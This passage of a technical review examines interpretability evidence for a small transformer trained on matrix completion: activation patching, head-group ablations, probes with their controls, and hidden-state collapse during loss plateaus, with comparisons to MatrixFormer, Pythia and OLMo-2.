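2. Run the model on $-X$, but replace the output of every head with the stored one.

At the masked entries, the mean squared difference between the model's answers and $X$ was about 0.014, and the difference from $-X$ was 0.8066, so the model gave the answers for $X$ even though its input was $-X$. If it had output exactly $X$, the expected difference from $-X$ would be four times 0.222, or about 0.89. Gopalani and colleagues conclude that the heads causally affect the output for missing entries.

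The conclusion is true, but the experiment could not have come out differently. Consider one masked position and follow it through the layers:

- Its starting vector is the mask token's embedding plus a positional embedding. The mask token has no sign, so this vector is the same for $X$ and $-X$.
- In the first layer, the position receives the stored attention output from the $X$ run. Its vector is now exactly what it was in that run.
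- The MLP works on each position separately. It has the same input as in the $X$ run and must give the same result.
- The same holds in the second, third and fourth layers.

The final output at that position is therefore identical to the unpatched output for $X$, and 0.014 is the model's ordinary masked error. This would be true of any transformer of this design, trained or untrained. The pre-drop model would also produce its usual outputs for $X$, which are all close to 0. The experiment confirms that masked positions get their information through attention, which follows from the architecture.

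Gupta and colleagues found a similar result in their study of tables. When they replaced the whole hidden state after a layer with the one from a clean run, the model's prediction recovered almost completely at every layer. The prediction had to recover, because the later layers then received only clean values.

Patching becomes informative when it covers only some of the heads. For example, one could patch in just the column heads of layer 2 from the $X$ run and measure how far the answers move from $-X$ towards $X$. Gopalani and colleagues do not report such a test. Gupta and colleagues did patch heads one at a time, and found that patching and ablation can give different results about which heads and layers matter most. Ablating their most important head did the most damage in the first layer, but restoring its clean output helped most six layers later. On the simpler of their two tasks,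 patching any of the three head positions restored the output to a similar extent, whereas ablating that one head had about five times the effect of ablating either of the others.

### Ablating one group at a time

The best evidence on particular heads comes from applying uniform ablation to each group separately. This table shows the post-drop model's errors without and with the ablation, and the last column gives the factor by which the total loss increased.

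| Group | Number of heads | Masked error without | Masked error with | Ratio of total losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed-copy | 2 | 0.0150 | 0.0260 | 1.76 |
| Masked-row | 3 | 0.0117 | 0.0245 | 2.09 |
| Longest-contiguous-column | 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0370 | 2.29 |
| Input-processing | 6 | 0.0157 | 0.1038 | 6.54 |
| Mask-ignoring | 9 | 0.0142 | 0.1885 | 13.26 |

The error without ablation ranges from 0.0117 to 0.0160, which shows roughly how much it varies between samples of matrices. All five effects are clearly larger than this variation.

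Ranking the groups by effect gives almost the same order as ranking them by size. Per head, the mask-ignoring group still raises the masked error most, but its lead over the weakest group shrinks from a factor of about 16 to between four and five. This per-head comparison is questionable because the effects aren't additive. The five increases total about 0.31, while ablating all 32 heads together raises the masked error by only about 0.21. Some groups must depend on one another, so removing either one causes much of the same increase in error.

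Layer also matters, because the input-processing heads are all in layer 1 and anything that goes wrong there affects the three layers above. Disabling most of the first layer's heads should have a large effect, whatever those heads do.

Comparing each group with random sets of the same number of heads is one way to deal with such differences. Huang did something similar for the five heads that mattered most to GPT-2 small on a copying task, but ablated each head on its own and averaged the effects. On held-out examples, ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers. Gopalani and colleagues have no such comparison. Matching the layers would be hard for the mask-ignoring group, because five of its nine heads are in layer 3, which has only three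 others, but random sets of nine heads from any layer would still be better than no comparison.

For comparison, they also ablated five of the heads that had no clear pattern in the first set of maps (heads (3, 3), (4, 2), (4, 5), (4, 6) and (4, 7)), and the masked error rose only from 0.0143 to 0.0158. The number of heads ablated therefore does not alone explain the large effects. However, four of these five heads are in the last layer, where no later attention depends on them.

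Head (3, 3) is in this nearly dispensable set and also in the mask-ignoring group, which has the largest effect. These results are compatible because the head may contribute little, or the other mask-ignoring heads may compensate when it is missing. Distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating (3, 3) on its own, and then again with the other mask-ignoring heads already disabled.

When BERT processes language, its output also depends more on some attention-head patterns than on others. In *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020), removing all the heads with diagonal patterns left a large BERT model unable to answer questions, while removing all those with vertical patterns lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%.

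### From need to role

A component needed for one task may be needed for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and MLPs most important for each of six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, disabling these components hurt performance more than disabling random components matched in number and type. But with one of their two selection methods, disabling the components chosen for a task lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those chosen for a different task. Similarly, the effect of Huang's five heads on copying was not reliably greater than their effect on arithmetic.

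The matrix model has only one task, but copying the observed entries can serve as a second. None of the five group ablations raises the error on those entries above 0.0003, so the damage is largely confined to inference. This counts against the idea that ablation merely disrupts the whole model.

The name "observed-copy heads" is misleading, because ablating these heads harms the model's predictions of masked entries more than its copying of observed ones. With both heads ablated, the model still copies observed entries with a typical error of about 0.017, while the error on masked entries rises from 0.015 to 0.026. The name does fit their attention maps, in which each position attends to itself, as it would if the heads copied.

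Gopalani and colleagues suggest that the input-processing heads may combine the token and positional embeddings into a form that later layers can use. The heads' attention maps barely change from one input to another, and ablating the heads has a large effect. Both findings are compatible with this role, but many other functions would fit them equally well. Gopalani and colleagues also only hypothesise that the model uses the contiguous-column heads in some way to compute the missing entries.

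The evidence that heads cause the answers is strongest for the mask-ignoring heads. Most of them attend to the observed entries in a missing entry's own column, which are among the entries the algebra requires, and without these heads as a group the model loses most of its ability to infer. What they extract from those entries is unknown. Two heads with identical attention maps can pass on different information, because the map only determines how much weight each position gets, and the value weights determine what the head takes from it.

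## What information do the embeddings and hidden states hold?

Attention maps do not show what information the heads pass on, so Gopalani and colleagues also examined the model's vectors. They tracked the token and positional embeddings through training and tested what they could decode from a trained model's hidden states.

### Token embeddings settle before the drop

The model's tokens start out as arbitrary IDs, so the embeddings can reflect the order of the numbers only after training. Gopalani and colleagues took the embeddings at step 50,000 for values between −1.5 and 1.5 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One of the top two directions separates positive numbers from negative ones, and position along the other varies smoothly with the size of the number. Opposite numbers, such as 0.8 and −0.8, also have embeddings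 of about the same length.

Projecting the embeddings from earlier steps onto the two directions from the final checkpoint shows that the tokens were already close to their final places in this arrangement before the loss dropped. The model's close copying during the plateau is further evidence of this, since it requires an accurate value for every token. Inference needs those values too, but the model had them before the plateau ended, so learning them can't be what ended it.

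### Positional embeddings cluster after it

Positional embeddings change later. By the end of training, positions in the same column (such as 3, 10 and 17) tend to lie close together in a t-SNE plot, even though nothing in the input marks where a row ends. These clusters first appear in the plots at step 20,000, about 5,000 steps after the drop.

This order is puzzling because column heads need some way of telling columns apart, and the loss has already fallen by step 20,000. The plots may partly explain it. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours close when it places high-dimensional vectors on a plane, but it can lose much of the other structure. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that one cannot always infer from the plot how strongly the original data cluster or how extreme the outliers are. In one of its examples, points that were almost equally far apart appear as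 two clear clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE leaves hidden, even after its settings are tuned.

The column clusters at the end of training are probably real, since t-SNE receives no column labels and is unlikely to sort 49 positions into roughly the right groups by accident. The lack of clusters before step 20,000 is weaker evidence that column structure was absent. t-SNE uses distances between whole vectors, but an attention head compares positions through its query and key matrices, which can select just a few directions. Each positional embedding starts as a random vector, so a small component that depends on the column could guide attention while the distances still mostly reflect the random part. The plots show that column structure becomes prominent after the drop, but it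 may have begun to form earlier. Comparing distances within and between columns in the full space at each checkpoint would be a better test of when it forms.

The trained model's performance on matrices of other sizes is consistent with the final clusters. When Gopalani and colleagues changed the number of rows, the model's error stayed close to that of nuclear norm minimisation, but it did worse when they changed the number of columns. Changing the number of rows leaves every position in its original column, while changing the number of columns moves some positions to a different one. In a matrix with six columns, for example, position 8 is in the second column instead of the first.

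### What a linear probe can show

Embeddings are the same for every matrix. Hidden states depend on the matrix, and the usual tool for studying them is a linear probe. If $h$ is the hidden state at some position after some layer, and $y$ is a quantity of interest, the probe predicts

$$\hat y = W h + b.$$

The researcher chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise the prediction error over many examples, leaves the model itself unchanged, and scores the probe on new examples. (For categories, such as parts of speech, the probe applies a softmax to $Wh + b$.)

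*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, explains what such a result can show. A probe that predicts a quantity well shows that the quantity can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that later layers use it. The information may also be present when a probe predicts badly, either in a form that no linear map can extract or spread over several positions, of which the probe reads only one.

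### Three probes of the matrix model

Gopalani and colleagues probed a twelve-layer model to make the contrast between layers clearer. Its layer numbers do not correspond to those of the four-layer model whose attention heads they had classified.

Gopalani and colleagues first trained a probe to predict all seven entries of row $i$ from the hidden state at position $(i,j)$, with 0 in place of each missing entry. It did much better after layers 3 and 4 than after any other layer. An observed entry's own token supplies only one of the seven numbers, so the others must have come through attention. By layer 3 or 4, a position therefore holds a good deal of information about its row, including two of the entries that the determinant formula would use. The researchers suggest that the model may use this information to compute the missing entries. They report no matching probe for the column, although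 the heads that mattered most in the ablations mostly follow columns.

Gopalani and colleagues also probed for the true value of a missing entry, using the hidden state at its position. The error fell gradually with depth. Low error at the last layer is almost inevitable, since the model computes its answers from those hidden states, so the decline across earlier layers is more informative. They take its uneven rate as a hint that each layer may improve on the previous layer's estimate, as an optimisation procedure would. But the curve is an average over many entries, and it would also fall gradually if the model worked out some entries completely at layer 5 and others at layer 9.

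The remaining probe predicted the first left singular vector, $u$, from the hidden state at each position. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of patterns in order of strength, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. The vector $u$ is the column vector of the strongest pattern, and its seven numbers give the share of that pattern in each row. The probe's error was large, and the average absolute cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors was not much above 0.3. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its absolute value averages about 0.31 for two independent random vectors of seven numbers, so the probe did little better than chance.

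Gopalani and colleagues call this result inconclusive. One reason to agree is that a matrix doesn't determine the sign of $u$. Flipping the signs of both $u$ and its partner row vector leaves their product unchanged, so the sign depends on the software that computes the decomposition. If the signs are effectively arbitrary, a probe fitted by squared error does best by predicting values close to zero, even when the hidden states determine $u$ perfectly apart from its sign. Taking the absolute value when scoring the probe doesn't correct the fit.

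The other reason is that the model doesn't have to use the singular vectors. Infinitely many pairs of vectors span the column space of a rank-2 matrix, and the model might represent any of them. A better target would be the 7 by 7 matrix that projects onto this space, which is the same for every choice of pair and sign.

### None of the probes covers the plateau

Gopalani and colleagues report all three probes only for the model after the drop. Their slides compare attention heads before and after the drop, but not hidden states. The probes therefore provide no evidence that the hidden states reorganise at the drop.

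It is tempting to fill this gap by assuming that the probes would have failed during the plateau. For the value of a missing entry this is plausible, since the model then outputs almost exactly 0 in every gap. But an output of 0 shows only that the last step of the computation ignores whatever the hidden states contain. The visible row could well be decodable earlier, because attention mixes information between positions even when the rest of the model makes no use of the result. (Other evidence does concern hidden states during a plateau: Gopalani and Hu found that in small transformers the states at different positions often become nearly parallel.)

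A proper comparison would need a new probe for each checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues explain, a model can represent the same information along different directions at different steps, so a probe fitted at step 50,000 could fail at step 4,000 even if the information is present.

### MatrixFormer and its row factors

A larger model, MatrixFormer, gives a much clearer result. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) introduced this transformer, which has 78 million parameters, was trained on more than a million synthetic matrices, and fills gaps in matrices of many shapes and sizes. Each of its eight blocks applies attention within rows and then within columns. Each row and column also has twelve extra tokens, which hold no matrix entry and can collect information about the row or column as a whole.

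Saha and colleagues generated matrices $X = UV^\top$ from normally distributed factors and hid 60% of the entries. They joined the twelve summary tokens of row $i$ into one vector and fitted a linear map from it to $U_i$, the row's coordinates in the hidden factors. They fitted the map on seven eighths of a matrix's rows and tested it on the rest, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the factors that the predictions account for.

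| Rank divided by matrix size | Held-out $R^2$ after the last block |
| --- | --- |
| 1/64 | 0.99 |
| 1/32 | 0.97 |
| 1/16 | 0.86 |

Before the first block, $R^2$ is zero because the summary tokens are identical for every row. Recovery gets worse as the rank rises. At a ratio of 1/16, recovery falls from 0.93 for matrices of size 64 with rank 4 to 0.73 for matrices of size 256 with rank 16.

This might seem to conflict with the failure to find singular vectors in the smaller model, but the two experiments differ in ways that could easily account for the results:

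- MatrixFormer's architecture separates rows from columns and provides tokens for summarising each. The BERT model has to learn the layout, and all its hidden states belong to individual entries.
- Saha and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each matrix. If the model represents the factors in a different coordinate system for each matrix, a separate map can correct for this. Gopalani and colleagues needed one map that worked for all matrices, since a single matrix has only seven rows.
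- The larger matrices determine their factors much better. A rank-2 matrix of size 128 has 508 degrees of freedom and, in this test, about 6,550 visible entries. The BERT model sees about 34 entries for 24 degrees of freedom.

The success of the MatrixFormer probe also does not show that the model computes with factors. Within one matrix, each complete row is a linear function of its factor coordinates, and another linear map recovers the coordinates from the row. A summary token that stored only the completed row would therefore pass the test. The result shows only that the summary tokens hold enough information to determine the row.

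Saha and colleagues also looked for clusters, but searched in the full space to avoid the trouble with t-SNE. They built a noisy 64 by 64 matrix with four groups of similar rows and averaged the hidden states within each row. They then ran a standard clustering algorithm on the averages, giving it the number of groups. Its agreement with the true groups rose from about chance before the first block to perfect after the last. They used a two-dimensional plot only to display the result.

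### Could the probe itself be doing the work?

Since a probe is a trained model, a high score may reflect what the probe has learned and reveal little about the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they created a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

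| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP's accuracy means much less because the MLP is so good at memorising. Selectivity can also affect which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

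Researchers disagree about what makes a good control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by its complexity as well as its accuracy. A quantity counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

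Controls can also test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the sequence. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

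Gopalani and colleagues used no control tasks, but the objection does not apply equally to their probes. It has little force against the probe for missing values, thanks to the way they generate the matrices. Two different entries in the same row are dependent but uncorrelated:

$$E[X_{ij}X_{il}] = \sum_{k=1}^{2} E[U_{ik}^2]\,E[V_{jk}]\,E[V_{lk}] = 0 \qquad (j \neq l),$$

because the numbers in $V$ average zero. The same holds for any other pair of entries. Across many matrices, the best linear prediction of a missing entry from the visible ones is therefore 0, with an error of about 0.222. A linear probe applied directly to the input could do no better than the model does on the plateau. If a probe on a hidden state does better, the network must already have combined the entries in some nonlinear way. Gopalani and colleagues also found that the probe's errors on training and test data were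 similar, so it had not just memorised its examples.

The visible-row probe is more open to doubt because its target is part of the input. The network only has to move the row's entries, not compute them, to make the row decodable, and an untrained network might do some of that by accident. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing probes with ones trained on random representations. Here, an untrained copy of the model would be a useful baseline for showing how much of the peak at layers 3 and 4 comes from training.

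MatrixFormer's probe has the most capacity. Its 9,216 inputs (twelve summary tokens of 768 numbers each) far outnumber the rows available for fitting, so it could match almost any target on those rows. Saha and colleagues therefore scored it only on held-out rows. As a control, they permuted the factors among the rows before fitting, and $R^2$ fell to between −0.03 and −0.01. Unlike assigning each word a random label, this control keeps the distribution of the targets intact and breaks only their link to the hidden states.

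### Is the information used?

Even a selective probe may detect information that has no effect on the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a direct test: if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property from its hidden states should make it worse at the task. When the probe has a single direction $w$, one can remove the component of the hidden state along it,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

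and let the model continue from $\tilde h$.

Removing only the intended information is difficult. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared three removal methods on the BERT language model. INLP, the method used in the original work on amnesic probing, repeatedly fits a classifier and removes the directions the classifier relies on. Mean projection removes one direction per category, found from the category averages. LEACE is designed to remove all linear information about the property while changing little else. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94.12% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy after each method removed detailed part-of-speech information, and after the same number of random directions were removed.

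| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without part of speech (%) | Accuracy without random directions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.86 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 |

INLP causes the largest fall, but random removal on the same scale does even more damage, so the fall isn't evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. The other two methods do give good evidence that it does, because targeted removal has a large effect and random removal has almost none.

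Neither Gopalani and colleagues nor Saha and colleagues report a test of this kind. For the visible row, one could remove the probe's seven directions after layer 3 or 4 and compare the result with removing seven random directions. If removing the probe's directions raised the masked error more, that would suggest that the model uses the row information. No rise would be harder to interpret, as Barez and colleagues point out, because a model can hold the same information in several places. For instance, if one erased a row from a single position, a later head might copy it back from the other six.

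The output comes from the last layer, so no test is needed to show that the model uses the missing values encoded there. In the middle layers, the value could be a by-product that later layers ignore and recompute. One could check this by replacing only the component along the probe's direction at a masked position with the same component from a run on another matrix, then seeing whether the final answer changes to match. This test could come out negative, unlike the swap of every head's output between $X$ and $-X$.

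MatrixFormer gives a clear example of information that is present but unused. Its decoder discards the summary tokens after the last block and computes each prediction from the missing entry's token alone. In earlier blocks, the factors in the summary tokens can influence the predictions through attention, but the $R^2$ of 0.99 comes from vectors that can no longer affect the output.

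## What happens inside the model during the plateau?

The matrix model's two main checkpoints are too far apart to show whether its internals change as suddenly as its loss. Gopalani and Hu followed a much smaller transformer through its plateau, on a task where they knew exactly what the model should attend to. That model's attention starts to improve while the loss is still almost flat.

### The moving-window sum

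The task is to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Each training sequence contains 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, a separator token and then 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first number, and every later output is the sum of two neighbours modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17):

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad (i \geq 2).$$

With four numbers instead of 16, the input 5, 9, 14, 3 gives the outputs 5, 14, 6, 0. Dividing 9 + 14 = 23 by 17 leaves a remainder of 6, and dividing 14 + 3 = 17 by 17 leaves 0.

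The model has one layer with one attention head, and it predicts each token from the ones before it. Its attention is linear, which means that it leaves out the softmax. At position $i$ the head outputs

$$W_O \sum_{j \leq i} A_{ij}\, W_V h_j, \qquad A_{ij} = (W_K h_j) \cdot (W_Q h_i),$$

where $h_j$ is the sum of the token and positional embeddings at position $j$. The weights $A_{ij}$ can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Gopalani and Hu made this choice because earlier work had blamed plateaus on the softmax, which can make gradients vanish. When they put the softmax back, the plateau became longer, so the softmax may prolong a plateau but isn't needed to produce one. Learning was also abrupt in models with up to six layers, and with plain gradient descent in place of Adam.

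The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, averaged over the sequence. It can't reach zero, because the 16 input numbers are random. A model that gets the first output right and guesses the other 15 should have a loss of about 2.6 per token, and a perfect model about 1.3.

### Three measures of the plateau

The attention progress measure is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the correct positions. If $\Omega$ now stands for the pairs of positions in the ideal attention map, where each output attends only to the one or two numbers it depends on, then

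$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}.$$

Attention spread evenly over all the available positions would score below 0.1.

The second measure, repetition frequency, is the fraction of outputs that equal the next one:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = \hat y_{i+1}].$$

Correct answers seldom repeat. Two neighbouring sums are equal only if $x_{i-1} = x_{i+1}$, so $\rho$ should be about 0.06.

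The third is the cosine similarity between the final hidden states at two output positions,

$$\text{COS}_{i,j} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|},$$

where $h_i$ now means the hidden state after the last layer. Gopalani and Hu averaged it over all pairs of output positions except those involving the first.

| Measure | At the start | During the plateau | After the drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
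| Attention progress | Near 0 | Rising | About 0.8 |
| Repetition frequency | Low | About 0.8 by around step 50, then falling | Low |
| Cosine similarity | Low | Up to about 0.95, then falling | Low |

Between steps 50 and 150, the model changes even though the loss barely moves. Attention progress rises noticeably, and the other two measures fall. One reason the loss stays nearly flat is that half of the right attention barely improves predictions, because knowing one of two neighbours rules out only one of the 17 possible sums.

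### A partial solution and a repeated token

During the plateau, the model already gets the first output right, which only requires copying. This is similar to the copying phase of the matrix model, but copying helps much less here because it covers only one output in 16. For the other outputs, the model mostly repeats a single token.

The model repeats tokens because its hidden states are nearly parallel, a condition Gopalani and Hu call representation collapse. Before computing token scores, the model rescales each hidden state to a standard size, so only the direction affects the scores. Nearly parallel states therefore produce nearly the same scores, and the same token scores highest at every position, even if only by a small margin. Since the loss is close to that of guessing, the model must be spreading its probability over many tokens, so a repetition frequency of 0.8 overstates how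 strongly it favors the repeated one.

Gopalani and Hu checked whether the model had picked up repetition from its training data. They used a running total modulo 17, in which two consecutive outputs are never equal. The model didn't repeat tokens back to back on this task, but it still used only a few different tokens in each answer, and the average cosine similarity reached 0.8. They also tried a task whose correct answer is the first number repeated 16 times. Its loss curve had no noticeable plateau, and a single training step brought the cosine similarity to about 0.5. Repetitive outputs are apparently easy for a transformer to learn, though Gopalani and Hu don't establish why.

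The collapse arises in the attention layer, where the states at different positions become parallel and much longer. We would expect this if the head added roughly the same large vector at every position. Suppose the states are initially perpendicular to one another with length 1, and the head adds a shared vector of length $L$, perpendicular to all of them. Their cosine similarity becomes $L^2/(1+L^2)$, which reaches 0.95 when $L$ is about 4.4. A head that has not yet learned to distinguish positions could easily add such a vector, since it would send every position much the same mixture.

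Collapse may accompany a plateau without causing it. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares backpropagation with direct feedback alignment, an alternative training method, on a synthetic task. In several conditions, the networks trained with backpropagation stayed near a constant guess for about as long as those trained with direct feedback alignment, but did not fully collapse.

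The matrix model had no general repetition bias, but it gave the same answer in every gap. Its hidden states at the gaps may well have been nearly parallel, though Gopalani and colleagues did not measure this.

### Changing attention during training

The rise in attention progress before the drop could be a coincidence. To test this, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant $c$ from a chosen training step onwards, for every output except the first.

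With a factor of $c = 10$ from the first step, the model learned the task sooner, and cosine similarity peaked at about 0.6 and stayed there only briefly. Introducing the same factor at step 25, 50 or 75 lowered the similarity immediately. With $c = 0.5$ or $0.2$, the plateau lasted longer, and for most of it the hidden states stayed collapsed and the outputs repetitive.

Multiplying by 10 is a large change. If 8% of the attention was on the correct positions, it raises that share to about 47%. The factors below 1 are a gentler test because the model can still reach the solution by learning larger weights. Their effect is good evidence that the length of the plateau depends partly on how long the model takes to build up attention at the right positions.

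Baherwani and colleagues obtained a similar result with softmax attention on two other tasks. In the first, each output bit depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd or even. When they added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, a one-layer model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. The second task is to predict how a row of coloured cells changes, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With 512 cells, a four-layer model made no progress in 10,000 training steps without the bonus, but learned right away with it.

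But attention did not always improve gradually. In the task with bits, the loss fell in several jumps. During one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from roughly uniform attention to the correct pattern for one output. Researchers therefore need to check each model for hidden progress during a plateau.

### Starting with the finished parts

Gopalani and Hu also took the weights of some components from the end of a normal run, held them fixed, and trained the rest of the model from random values.

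| Parts fixed at their final values | Loss plateau | Hidden-state collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | Cosine similarity up to about 0.95 |
| Embeddings, queries and keys | No | Up to about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | No | Up to about 0.15 |
| MLP | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings and output layer | Yes | Yes |

The successful runs included both the final embeddings and the final attention weights. The last row shows that the embeddings alone are not enough. A working attention map therefore removes the plateau, and it needs both the embeddings and the attention weights.

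Gopalani and colleagues had earlier done the reverse with the matrix model. They reset one kind of component to random values, froze everything else at its step 50,000 values, and trained only what they had reset. This tests whether learning a component is enough to cause a plateau, while the first design tests whether already having it is enough to avoid one.

| Part retrained | Loss plateau | Time of the drop |
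| --- | --- | --- |
| Token embeddings | No | No sudden drop |
| MLPs | No | No sudden drop |
| Attention layers | Yes | Before step 15,000 |
| Positional embeddings | Yes | Just before step 40,000 |
| Everything (normal training) | Yes | About step 15,000 |

The token embeddings and MLPs learn quickly once the rest of the model works. The attention layers still go through a plateau, even when the rest of the model already works perfectly, which agrees with the results on the moving-window sum.

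Surprisingly, training only the 49 positional embeddings, with the rest of the model already trained, takes more than twice as long as training the whole model from scratch. Gopalani and colleagues don't explain this. A plausible reason is that the frozen attention heads work with only one particular arrangement of positions, which the new embeddings have to find. In normal training the heads and embeddings develop together, so they can settle on any arrangement that suits both. If this explanation is right, the 40,000 steps don't measure how hard it is to learn positions in an ordinary run. The curves also show only one run per component, so small differences in timing mean little.

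Both sets of experiments point to the same bottleneck, but "attention" has to include the positional information that the heads use.

Transplanting attention weights did not end the matrix model's plateau, but a similar transplant can succeed when the two checkpoints are close together. Baherwani and colleagues took the first saved Pythia checkpoint that could complete a given prompt and copied its attention maps for that prompt into the previous checkpoint. Copying the maps of 16 heads recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability. They had chosen those heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large recovery more likely. Even so, the earlier checkpoint must already have had most of what it needed to use the copied maps.

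### Measuring progress without the answer

The attention progress measure requires a correct attention map for comparison. For the moving-window sum, the task's definition determines that map. The matrix model distributes its computation across 32 heads in four layers, and many different distributions could solve the problem, so there is no single correct map for these heads. Baherwani and colleagues point out that natural language has no single correct map either.

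Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, as others did for modular addition. Researchers can use such a measure to show afterwards that a change was under way, but not to predict an ability whose mechanism nobody has yet seen. Hidden-state collapse is easier to look for because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer.

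### Collapse in early language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for collapse in four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint 100 science questions from the ARC-Easy test, let it generate eight tokens, and compared the final-layer hidden states for those tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the outputs were a single repeated token, such as a line break.

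Repeated tokens would make hidden states similar in any model, since the model keeps processing the same input. Gopalani and Hu therefore also sampled tokens from the models' predicted probabilities, and the results were much the same.

For OLMo-2 7B, another openly available language model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Step 150 is the earliest trained checkpoint available, so the start of the collapse can't be observed. The same is true of the smaller OLMo-2 1B, because its developers released no checkpoints between steps 0 and 300, according to *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026).

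Other researchers have found an early collapse by measuring effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of hidden states really uses. If $p_k$ is the share of the variance along direction $k$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and about 1.2 when one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured it in Pythia and OLMo-2 models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. Effective rank fell rapidly at the very start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same sequence for Pythia-1.4B, using a related measure of dimensionality.

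These results differ somewhat from those of Gopalani and Hu, who measured cosine similarity between positions within one output. Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared the last tokens of many different texts. A large vector shared by all the states would also raise their cosine similarity without changing their variance around the average. The early collapse in the language models resembles what happens during the small model's plateau, but the language models' overall loss fell almost continuously, with no matching plateau.

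### Does collapse predict later abilities?

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) makes the strongest case that hidden states change before accuracy rises. Billa trained transformers of six sizes on eight simple tasks, including sorting and multiplication, and tracked the effective rank of the hidden states for each task. Effective rank always fell within about the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the hard tasks, accuracy passed 50% only afterwards. In three Pythia models, effective rank fell by 50 to 90% from its initial value, reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256, and then partly recovered.

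This order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. Collapse came early for every task, so it would have come before any ability that took thousands of steps to learn. Billa also found that the size of the drop in effective rank did not predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

In one of Billa's comparisons, the collapse gave no indication of how differently two models would end up performing on the same set of logical deduction puzzles. Pythia-2.8B went through collapse and recovery within the first 1,000 steps. It still solved none of the puzzles at step 10,000, but solved 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. Pythia-410M had a similar collapse, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

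Low effective rank isn't a reliable sign of trouble either, at least in a model's weights. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes a 14-million-parameter model whose weights had a much lower effective rank than those of a comparison model, yet its loss did not deteriorate. The collapse in early Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints is real, but so far we can infer little from it about those models' later abilities.

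### Is the drop an artefact of the metric?

A well-known objection is that sudden improvements come from the way researchers score models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if all $L$ tokens are right, the expected score is roughly $p^L$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score on a five-token answer rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59.

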